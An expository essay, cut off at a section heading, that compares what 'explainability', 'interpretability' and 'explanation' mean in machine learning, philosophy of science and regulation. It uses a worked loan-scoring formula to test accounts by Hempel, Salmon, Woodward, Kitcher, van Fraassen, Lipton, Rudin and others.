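# What "explainability" and "explanation" mean in machine learning, philosophy and human-computer interaction

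## The words, and the choices every definition has to make

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In the 1970s, researchers were already looking for ways to explain expert systems, programs that applied rules from human specialists, because they had come to contain too many rules for users to follow. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) date the field's revival to 2016. By then, developers wanted tools to explain deep neural networks, which learn their own internal rules from data, and the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which made explanation a legal matter.

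Hardly anyone in the field denies that AI systems should be explainable, but people disagree about what that requires. A single example, a refused loan, illustrates most of the disagreements.

### Five people and one refusal

Take a bank that scores each loan application with one formula. Income is in thousands of euros a year, debt is a percentage of income, and the last item is the number of years the applicant has lived at the present address:

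score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years at address

The bank approves any application with a score of at least 0. One applicant has an income of 40, debt of 30 and 2 years at the address, so the score is 2.0 − 3.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. The bank refuses the loan, and five people ask it to explain.

The applicant wants to know what to do next, such as whether to pay off some debt or contest the decision. With debt at 24 per cent instead of 30, the score would be exactly 0 and the bank would approve. European law supports the applicant's request for an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned an Austrian customer whose phone company refused a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the scoring company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which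 personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could help.

The model's developer already has the formula and has no use for any of that. The developer wants to find out whether the formula is any good, for example whether the 0.20 for each year at an address reflects how people really repay or a mistake in the old records. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with explanation methods. Understanding patterns in data was a goal for 20 of them, and debugging was a goal for 18. Only 3 mentioned complying with regulations. The sample is small, but most of these people clearly did not have the applicant's legal claim in mind.

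A philosopher of science asks the more basic question of what makes an answer an explanation. "Your score was below 0" is true, but it may only restate the bank's rule. Philosophers have argued about this since Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the first formal theory of explanation in 1948. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five later rival theories, each with its own definition.

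The interface designer has a phone screen and perhaps twenty seconds of the applicant's attention, and wants to know which sentence will enable the applicant to act. More detail can make an explanation worse. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Crash investigators need a full record of the car's processing, while the driver only needs to know, at once, that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

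Finally, a campaigner asks why the bank counts years at an address at all, what data the weights came from, how often the scores are wrong and who is worse off because of them. Some authors define explainability broadly enough to cover all of these questions, as well as energy use.

The campaigner's question has a real counterpart in Germany. SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people. In March 2026 it introduced a new score, which replaced some 250 data points with twelve criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. One of the twelve is how long a person has lived at their current address. The score is the sum of the points earned on each criterion, much as in the loan formula. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and promises that people can work it out themselves without statistical expertise.

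Consumers still complained. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), reviewed cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026. One man could not tell which factors had changed his rating or how he might improve it. Another consumer asked what a home has to do with finances. The advice centres had selected especially striking cases, so the review doesn't show how common such complaints are. Publishing the arithmetic would not answer the second consumer's question, because a person can add up every point correctly and still not know why their address is one of the factors.

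One document probably could not satisfy all five people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality and accountability regulators and auditors look for can conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

### The vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is the rule that turns inputs into an output. Here the formula is the model, and the output is the score and the refusal that follows from it. A real model usually gets its weights through training, in which a program fits them to past cases, rather than from developers choosing them by hand.

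People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Sometimes this is because the owner keeps the model secret. Other models are open to inspection, but their rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection", a phrase Beaudouin and colleagues take from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the rules any simpler. The loan formula is a useful test case because only secrecy could make it a black box. Once the bank has published it, any remaining disagreement over whether the bank has explained the refusal is about what counts as an explanation.

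Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands that information. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object falling off a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how much they understand depends on how much physics they know. The Austrian phone case also involved the difference between having information and understanding it. According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, a Vienna court had ruled that the customer should get at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the concrete values. The European court did not rule out disclosing these, but it held that communicating an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

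In the loosest sense, an explanation is whatever someone offers to make something understood, and its recipient is the person it is meant for. What qualifies as an explanation is disputed. A system has explainability if somebody can explain it, so what counts as explainable depends on the definition of explanation. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model. Many authors treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, and Beaudouin and colleagues argue that ordinary English gives no reason to do otherwise, since to interpret something is to explain its meaning. They also note that data scientists prefer "interpretability", while most policy documents use "explainability". *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), however, reports that people who build AI applications use both. In October 2026, Zhong, in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent.

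A post-hoc explanation of a model is one made after the model is trained, usually with a separate method. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast this with glass-box models, whose logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. The loan formula is a glass box. Other papers use the term "post-hoc" differently. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) calls an explanation post-hoc if it comes after the event it explains, and Beaudouin and colleagues use the term to mean explaining one particular decision.

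### A definition with blanks in it

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, wanted a definition that software engineers could use. They gathered 229 papers from several disciplines, 104 through a manual search and 125 by following citations, then extracted the competing definitions and debated them in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. They arrived at this definition: a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A and in a context C, if and only if there is an explainer E who, by giving some information I, enables A to understand X in C.

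On this definition, "Is the loan model explainable?" has no answer until someone specifies what the definition leaves open, such as the audience and the setting. The arithmetic is explainable in one line to the developer at a desk, but it may not be to an applicant who has never met a weighted sum and is reading a phone on the bus. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives an earlier version of the idea, with the example of a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and straight back on again because of an accident report. The raw log of traffic messages contains that report, so the log explains the detour to an engineer. The average driver would get nothing from the log, but a symbol on the map would be enough.

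Chazette and colleagues offer this as a template for one profession, and the agreement of six experts does not make it the common meaning of the word. It is useful because it separates four choices that people who define explainability often make together without saying so.

Someone has to decide what to explain. Chazette and colleagues found papers about explaining the system as a whole, its reasoning, its internal parameters, its intentions, its behaviour, its individual decisions, its knowledge about the user and its performance, including predictive accuracy. In the loan example, we could explain the refusal or the formula. The campaigner's error rates are relevant only if performance is one of the things to be explained.

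A definition also has to settle what counts as an explanation. To explain the refusal, the bank could list the three contributions, 2.0, −3.0 and 0.4. It could name a change that would have reversed the decision, compare the applicant with someone it approved, or give its commercial reason for avoiding people in debt. All four answers may be true. Chazette and colleagues accept any that enables understanding, but a philosopher who thinks explanations must cite causes will find that far too broad.

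Their definition also requires a recipient, which is a choice. One could instead hold that an explanation is a relation between facts and is just as good if nobody reads it. Of the five philosophical theories in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, all except causal realism are pragmatic, meaning they tie explanation to the people who give or receive it.

The definition of explainability affects how researchers can test whether an explanation worked. For Chazette and colleagues, one advantage of defining explainability through understanding is that researchers can measure it with questionnaires or usability tests. Bohlender and Köhl more cautiously distinguish feeling that one has understood from understanding. They also warn against judging by results alone, because an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. If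 a definition leaves out the recipient, researchers cannot use questionnaires and need another kind of test, such as comparing the explanation with the model.

Machine-learning researchers seldom state these choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the team agreed with 88% of the 25 answers it checked by hand, but errors at that rate would not account for the gap.

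### Vague, ambiguous or disputed

People often complain that nobody knows what explainability means. Ciatto and colleagues, for instance, object that the X in XAI is undefined. This complaint can be about vagueness, ambiguity or a real disagreement, and the remedy depends on which it is.

A word is vague when people agree on its meaning but cannot say where it stops applying. "Understanding" is vague, as Bohlender and Köhl admit of their own definition. An applicant who knows that their debt was too high understands something about the refusal. One who also knows that 24 per cent would have been low enough understands more, and one who can score any application by hand surely understands the model. There is no clear point at which understanding begins, but a bank or a researcher can set one for practical purposes, such as eight correct predictions out of ten.

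"Explainability" is ambiguous, and some sources use it and "interpretability" in nearly opposite senses. *AI RMF 1.0*, the framework for managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and "interpretability" for what its output means in view of the system's purpose. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, of whom ten said that explainability concerns a model's output regardless of its inner workings, and ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. If a bank that followed NIST signed a contract for "explainability" with a supplier that used the word as the interviewees did, the bank could expect an account of the formula while the supplier planned to provide an account of each loan refusal.

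Beaudouin and colleagues call the term "vague" because it means many things in many contexts. That makes it ambiguous rather than vague, and writers can fix this by saying which meaning they intend. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says there is no consensus on technical definitions of the two words, but that their rough meaning is not in dispute. However, the meanings it gives are close to the interviewees' and far from NIST's.

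Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats inconsistent terms and disagreement on fundamental questions as separate faults of the field, and Leue and colleagues provide a good example of the second. After comparing the definition by Chazette and colleagues with three related ones, they proposed a stricter requirement, that an explanation should consist of provably correct information that measurably helps the recipient. Suppose a separate program, which has only observed the bank's past decisions, tells the applicant that the loan was refused because of debt. The statement is true and helps the applicant understand the refusal. Chazette and colleagues can count it as an explanation, but Leue and colleagues cannot, because nobody derived it from a provably correct model of the system.

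Even if the two sides adopted separate terms, "explanation" and "certified explanation", they would still have to settle which of them people ought to get. Leue and colleagues favour the stricter answer. One of their cases is an ambulance driver who asks a traffic system for a safe way through a junction, where a wrong answer could kill someone. They concede that something can be an explanation without being correct, and that models of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct because they always idealise. They want correctness in the definition because false explanations are undesirable, which is a claim about what to demand of a bank or a traffic system. That demand seems right for the junction, to strict and lenient readers alike. The case for it is much weaker for a loan refusal, where a true rule of thumb may be all the applicant needs.

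## What philosophers count as an explanation

Long before computer scientists took up the subject, philosophers of science disagreed about whether an explanation has to be true and whether anyone has to understand it. Their theories mostly concern why things happen, such as why the score came out at −0.6. They leave out other kinds of explaining, such as saying what a word means or how to bake a pie, so they don't cover advice on how the refused applicant might get a loan next year.

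### Deriving the score from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury level drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass tube first and expands it. The level then rises as the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass. According to Hempel and Oppenheim, facts about this thermometer and general laws about heat and expansion explain the drop and the rise because together they logically imply that both will happen.

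"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets four conditions for explaining an event. A description of the event must follow logically from the explanation's premises. At least one premise must be a general law, and the derivation must depend on it. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

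The bank can meet most of these conditions in one line. If the formula counts as a law, a score of −0.6 follows from it and the applicant's income of 40, debt of 30 and 2 years at the address. But it is doubtful whether the formula is a law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". The second may be true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. The loan formula is somewhere in between. It is more than a summary of past cases, because it determines what anyone would score, including people who never apply. But it holds at only one bank, and only until the bank changes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, biology and economics are full of such narrow generalisations, and philosophers disagree about whether to call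 them laws or to accept that explanations don't need laws. No machine-learning model is a law of nature, so this account can apply to AI only if the requirement for a law is relaxed.

Hempel and Oppenheim would call "your debt was too high" incomplete, because they hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. In a similar example they discuss, a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Someone who knew only that the applicant's debt was high could not have predicted −0.6, or even the refusal, since other people with the same debt get loans.

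They require an explanation's premises to be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then a correct explanation could stop being one when new evidence arrived. They preferred to say that such an account had never been a correct explanation. So if the bank sent the applicant last year's formula by mistake, and that formula also happened to give −0.6, the bank would not have explained the score, however good its reasons for thinking the formula was current. Leue and colleagues go further by demanding provably correct information, since people can state truths they cannot prove.

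The best-known objection to the account concerns a flagpole. From its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, we can derive the length of its shadow, and this seems to explain the shadow. But we can also derive the height from the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the loan. Rearranging the formula gives the applicant's income:

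income = (−0.6 + 3.0 − 0.4) ÷ 0.05 = 40

This derivation is valid, its premises are true and it uses the same law. However, it does not explain why the person earns €40,000 a year, because the bank's score of −0.6 did not cause that income.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a second kind of counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he won't get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Likewise, the bank refuses every left-handed applicant with a score below 0. If our applicant is left-handed, the refusal follows from that generalisation, but being left-handed doesn't help explain it.

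### Causes, and what would change the score

Salmon concluded that the account had left out causes. In 1971 he tried to account for them using statistics, proposing that we explain an event by listing the factors that change its probability. Pills don't change a man's chance of pregnancy, so they aren't part of the explanation, and left-handedness is excluded from the loan case for the same reason. This was a significant break with Hempel, who, as Salmon recalls in his survey *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, took an explanation to be an argument. A list of relevant factors doesn't have to make the event likely. Penicillin can help explain a patient's quick recovery even if only one in five patients who take it recovers quickly.

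Different causes can produce the same statistics. Suppose the bank refuses more people from one district. Perhaps their address lowers their scores, or perhaps their low incomes do, because people with low incomes can only afford to live there. We know that the bank's formula ignores the district, but someone who saw only a table of refusals by district would not know that.

In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes, arguing that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and collisions that led to it. A genuine causal process can carry a mark. If a car scrapes a wall, the scrape stays on the car as it drives away. The car's shadow is not a causal process, because any bend it takes on while crossing the wall disappears once it has passed. Explaining the loan refusal would mean following electrical signals through the bank's computer until the refusal appears on a screen. Salmon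 would presumably have rejected the formula on its own as an explanation. He seems to have denied that even the ideal gas law explains how a gas behaves, because it traces no continuous process.

That is hard to accept. Christopher Hitchcock also pointed out in 1995 that tracing processes is not enough even where it is possible. A billiard ball can pass on a chalk mark as well as momentum, but only the momentum affects where the balls go. Likewise, the computer's signals carry both the applicant's name and the applicant's debt. To say that the debt lowered the score and the name did not, we have to know how the score depends on each. Salmon conceded in 1997 that an explanation needs statistical relevance as well as causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the two together are enough.

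James Woodward's interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is about this dependence. Roughly, one thing helps to explain another if an intervention on the first, which affects the second by no other route, would change the second. With the other two figures fixed, the applicant's score would rise to 0 if debt fell to 24 per cent, if income rose to 52 or if the time at the address rose to 5 years. Changing the applicant's name would not affect the score, so the name does not help to explain it. The account also avoids the flagpole problem, because overwriting the score in the bank's records would not change the applicant's income. Of the accounts so far, this one fits the loan best. Under it, "with debt of 24 per cent you would have been approved" is an explanation of the refusal as well as useful advice.

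The income the applicant needs depends on what stays fixed. If debt stays at 30 per cent of income, the applicant needs €52,000. But if the debt stays at the €12,000 the applicant owes now, a pay rise also lowers the percentage, and an income of about €45,200 is enough. Both answers are correct, but an applicant who heard only the higher one might give up too soon.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, discusses a similar case in which a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows that Tom is cautious and would disconnect the fuse first, says there would be no explosion. They are holding different things fixed, and van Fraassen thinks nothing in science determines which to choose. He concludes that science neither contains nor implies such statements, unless they have the same truth value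 in every context. The loan example gives some reason to doubt this. The applicant's circumstances determine whether to hold the percentage or the sum fixed, but once someone has chosen, the formula determines the answer regardless of anyone's interests.

### One pattern for every applicant

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher observes that Hempel's main rivals all tried to keep some part of his view. Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are derivations. He held that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with strict limits on what can go into each pattern. Newton's physics is a standard example because it covers both falling objects on earth and the motions of the planets.

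On this view, the formula explains the score of −0.6 because it also gives everyone else's score. A bank that gave a separate account of each applicant's score would explain less, even if every account were true. Kitcher can also reject the backwards derivation of income. We already explain incomes by people's jobs and the hours they work, and we need that pattern for the many people who have never asked this bank for a loan. Deriving incomes from scores would add another pattern without adding any new conclusions.

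Kitcher wanted to derive the direction of causation from unification without assuming it. Eric Barnes replied in 1992 that this doesn't work for the solar system. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' future positions and velocities from their present ones, and their present ones from their future ones. The two patterns of derivation unify equally, yet we ordinarily think that the present explains the future and not the other way round.

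Kitcher's account helps more with the campaigner's question about why the bank counts years at an address. He says that science reduces "the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate", and the applicant has to accept the 0.20 for each year as one of those facts. The bank would explain more if it could derive the 0.20 from something general about how people repay, but it may know only that people who had stayed at the same address repaid more often.

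Medicine is often in the same position. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses Alex John London's argument that we should judge AI by how well it works rather than by whether we can explain it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Buijsman replies that doctors could always explain why they chose aspirin, because they knew it had worked for similar patients. The bank, too, can explain why it refused the loan without knowing why people who stay at one address for a long time tend to repay. But it shouldn't present its reason for the refusal as an explanation of that pattern.

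### Which question the bank is answering

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact the questioner asks about. The contrast class is the set of alternatives they have in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of information would count as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose.

What counts as a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on the contrast class, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the question is why he ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but a poor one if the question is why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden.

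Suppose the refused applicant has a colleague with the same income and debt who has lived at one address for ten years. The colleague scores 1.0 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks why the bank approved the colleague and not them, the answer is the colleague's eight extra years at the address, since their incomes and debts are the same. If the applicant asks the same question about a neighbour who differs only in having a debt of 10 per cent, the answer is the neighbour's lower debt. What explains the refusal therefore depends on the reference case, the case with which we compare the applicant, even though the formula and the applicant's score stay the same. Tim Miller made this idea central to his 2019 account of what explainable AI can learn from the social sciences.

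Some why-questions have no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. If a mother asks why one of her sons has paresis and the others do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If everyone at the son's country club has had untreated syphilis and someone asks why he alone developed paresis, there is no answer. If someone asked why the loan formula gave different results for two applicants with identical figures, the question would need correcting, because the formula always gives the same result for the same figures.

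Why-questions that involve a contrast need not undermine traditional theories of explanation such as Hempel's. *Discussion: The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that these questions and plain why-questions can be given equivalent readings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that traditional theories can accept that people's interests select the question. Those theories would face a real threat if people's interests also determined whether a given fact answers a fully specified question.

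Van Fraassen seems to believe this too, and supports it with a story about a tower whose height explains why its shadow reaches a terrace. A servant says that the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace. In that case the shadow seems to explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon answered that the owner's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They seem right. If a bank manager had chosen the weight on debt so that people like our applicant would fail, the manager's intention would explain the weight, but the applicant's −0.6 still would not.

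They also objected that van Fraassen sets no limits on the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this out. But then his theory is little help when scientists agree on the facts and dispute whether those facts explain anything, as often happens in explainable AI.

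### Whether anyone has to understand it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts Hempel's interest in logical form and Salmon's interest in real processes with a tradition that treats explanation as something people do for each other, to answer questions and further understanding. Suppose the bank sends a letter with a correct derivation of −0.6 to an applicant who can't read mathematical notation. Hempel could say the letter contains an explanation that the applicant didn't understand. Someone who thinks explaining requires the listener to understand would say the bank hasn't explained anything yet. They disagree only about what counts as explaining, but that matters if the bank has a duty to explain. In the Austrian phone case, the European court in effect sided with the recipient when it found that an algorithm alone was not enough.

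At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that explanations are physical parts of the world and need no words. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, quote Carl Craver's remark that explanations in this sense aren't right or wrong: "They just are." On this view, the circuits in the bank's computer would be the explanation for the refusal even if the bank never wrote to anyone. Erasmus and colleagues don't think this view is useful for AI, because every network would automatically have an explanation, while people who call for explainable AI want something that someone can state. In Erasmus and colleagues' own view, an explanation is a text that maps accurately onto the world, whether or not it helps anybody.

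Whether an explanation must be true is a separate question from whether it depends on context. Van Fraassen makes explanation depend on context as much as anyone does, but he still requires explanations to be true. He adds that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information needed to give explanations, but would have no explanations.

Understanding depends on the person. Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An applicant has some understanding of this kind if they can see at once that more debt means a lower score, but not if they can only copy the sum into a calculator. Michael Strevens says that understanding means grasping a correct explanation. Erasmus and colleagues find that most recent work assumes nobody can understand something without having an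 explanation of it. Peter Lipton argued against this in his 2009 chapter *Understanding without Explanation*.

### Applying the theories to AI

Suppose the bank now replaces its formula with a neural network, which also gives our applicant −0.6. Nobody can follow its calculations, so an analyst looks for a simple formula that behaves like the network for similar applicants, and finds this one:

score ≈ 2.4 − 0.10 × debt

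It works well for debts between 20 and 40 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the network's scores start to fall again, because it gives low scores to people who have never borrowed.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter, compares such approximations to simplified scientific models, citing the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. It also compares them to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. An analyst who knows where the simple formula applies can use it to calculate what would happen if debt fell to 24. An applicant might wrongly conclude that less debt is always better, pay off all of it and get a worse score. The paper therefore calls for the field to pay more attention to contrastive explanations, which answer the person's question directly.

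According to Erasmus and colleagues, Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can reach understanding in other ways, such as through a simpler model of how the whole system works or a post-hoc account of a single decision. Páez was willing to give up Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be true, because many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet.

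Erasmus and colleagues reply that neural networks can be explained. Their example is a network with 18 layers and millions of weights that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why it classified one image as dense, we can list every weight and input value, add the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and derive the result. This meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation, provided that we count the network's rules as law-like. Nobody could take in the whole derivation, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation, even if its complexity makes it a worse one and much harder to understand.

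They make the same argument for three other accounts: Hempel's statistical explanation, Salmon's causal processes, and a more recent "new mechanist" view that explains things by their parts and what the parts do. The case for the derivation is convincing, but the others are weaker. To explain the 77% statistically, for instance, they would cite the training procedure and the images as laws and evidence, but they don't state a law from which anything like 77% would follow. They also treat signals between the network's nodes as Salmon's causal interactions, although Salmon meant physical processes and a node is usually a step in a program. They describe all of these as sketches.

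They also set Woodward's account aside because it requires explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they think should not affect whether something is explainable. But the account seems worth keeping. It centres on how an outcome depends on its causes, which is unusually easy to study in a network, since anyone with access can change an input and run the network again.

If networks are already explainable, they must lack something else. Erasmus and colleagues say it is interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, for people with an income of 40 and 2 years at their address, the original loan formula shortens to 2.4 − 0.10 × debt, so it is easy to see that their debt limit is 24. This interpretation is local because it covers only some applicants, but it is exact for that group. The analyst's formula for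 the network looks the same and is also local, but it is approximate. Making an approximation more accurate can also make it harder to understand. Researchers who convert useful networks into decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, tend to get very large trees, and the gain in understanding shrinks as the tree grows.

Páez might well give the applicant the same sentence about debt as Erasmus and colleagues would. They disagree partly about the word "explanation" and partly about whether understanding requires one, which Lipton denied it does. Their views also differ in practice, because Erasmus and colleagues require an interpretation to show how the new explanation relates to the old one. The analyst must therefore be able to say how closely the simple formula follows the network, and for whom. If understanding were the only goal, and nothing tied it to the network, a convincing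 story could be enough.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher tries to explain how a false account can give real understanding. Some critics say that post-hoc methods merely rationalise, because they use a separate system that works quite differently from the original. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely do the same. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps physicists understand gases. The analyst's formula similarly leaves out most of what the network does, and may be better for that reason.

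This is a good reply to anyone who rejects every simplification, but it doesn't show that a particular simplification is harmless. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, but the applicant doesn't know that the simple formula fails below 10 per cent. And if the network really responds to the applicant's district, where people happen to have high debts, then "debt" is the wrong answer and paying some off won't help. A formula fitted only to past decisions could easily contain this mistake, for the same reason that Salmon's statistics could not identify causes.

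According to Buijsman, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that if we explain a black box with a second system, we need a reason to trust the second system, and so on without limit. Buijsman accepts that the accuracy of approximations is hard to check, but denies that every method has this problem. Some methods produce claims that we can test on the model itself. To find out whether a debt of 24 per cent would have been enough, the bank can enter 24, keep everything else the same and run the network again.

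## How machine learning defines explanation: a computation on a model

Explanations in machine learning are usually computations on a model, such as entering a debt of 24 per cent and running the network again. Researchers ask what to compute and report, and rarely ask whether a model's rule is a law or whether the applicant understands it. Their methods are precise enough to write as formulas, but their definitions of "interpretability" and "explanation" are much less precise, and some contradict each other.

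### Four definitions

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that papers often call models interpretable without defining the term. It concludes that the word covers several ideas and divides them into transparency and post-hoc interpretability.

Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can understand how it works, which takes more than having the information available. A model is simulatable if someone can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if we understand how the training works, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. The loan formula is simulatable and decomposable. A weighted sum with ten thousand inputs would not be simulatable, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier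 to follow.

Post-hoc interpretability covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model, such as a written justification or a list of similar past cases. People are interpretable only in this sense. Nobody can trace the workings of a loan officer's brain, but the officer can give reasons. Those reasons may be misleading. Universities, for example, have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when discrimination was often the real cause. Lipton warns that explanations of models can mislead in the same way.

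Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition is only as clear as the word "explain". Their main aim was to work out how to test explanations, with or without human subjects. They also deny that every system needs to be interpretable. For example, a machine can sort letters by postal code without explaining itself, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. But a bank that wants a fair loan model needs an interpretable one, because it can't write down in advance everything that fairness requires.

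In their 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that researchers misuse "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. They describe interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, any procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. The loan formula would then be interpretable, but not explainable until somebody added such a procedure. However, their glossary defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which is nearly Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and sounds active. They finally define an explainable AI relative to an audience, as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for that audience.

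Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that "explanation" most commonly means "a separate model" that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Rudin thinks this use is misleading and would rather call such models summaries of predictions. A model that people can understand without help provides its own explanation, so it doesn't need a second model.

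These differences matter once the bank replaces its formula with the neural network and an analyst approximates the network with 2.4 − 0.10 × debt.

| | The loan formula | The network plus the analyst's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparent | Not transparent, but interpretable post hoc |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable | Interpretable, if the approximation makes it understandable |
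| Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable | Explainable; interpretable only by their glossary |
| Rudin | Interpretable, and its own explanation | Not interpretable, and summarised rather than explained |

A regulator who required an "interpretable" credit model would therefore allow the network under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and forbid it under Rudin's.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

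Rudin argues that approximations of a black box should not be called explanations. If a separate model matched the black box perfectly, the bank could use that model and discard the black box. So if the bank still needs the black box, the separate model must be wrong about some of its decisions. A model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those it gets wrong.

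A separate model may use different inputs from the original even if it predicts the original's outputs very well. Suppose a program predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". According to Rudin, journalists at ProPublica made the mistake of treating such a model as a description of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They fitted a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, which may not be true.

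Rudin's best argument is that the bank may not need a black box. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin argues that such results are common when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as income and debt.

But an explanation can be exact without reproducing the whole model, so "explanations must be wrong" is too strong if it covers everything people call an explanation. "With debt of 24 per cent you would have been approved" can be exactly true of a network. Rudin gives another example, in which a bank's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, each sufficient. The bank need only show the applicant one that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. That model is understandable by design, so the example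 also supports Rudin's advice about which models to build.

People who build explanation methods accept much of Rudin's description. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat any explanation of a prediction as a model. They say that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex model must be explained with an interpretable approximation. Like Rudin, they recognize that the approximation differs from the original model, but they still call it an explanation.

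### How practitioners use the two words

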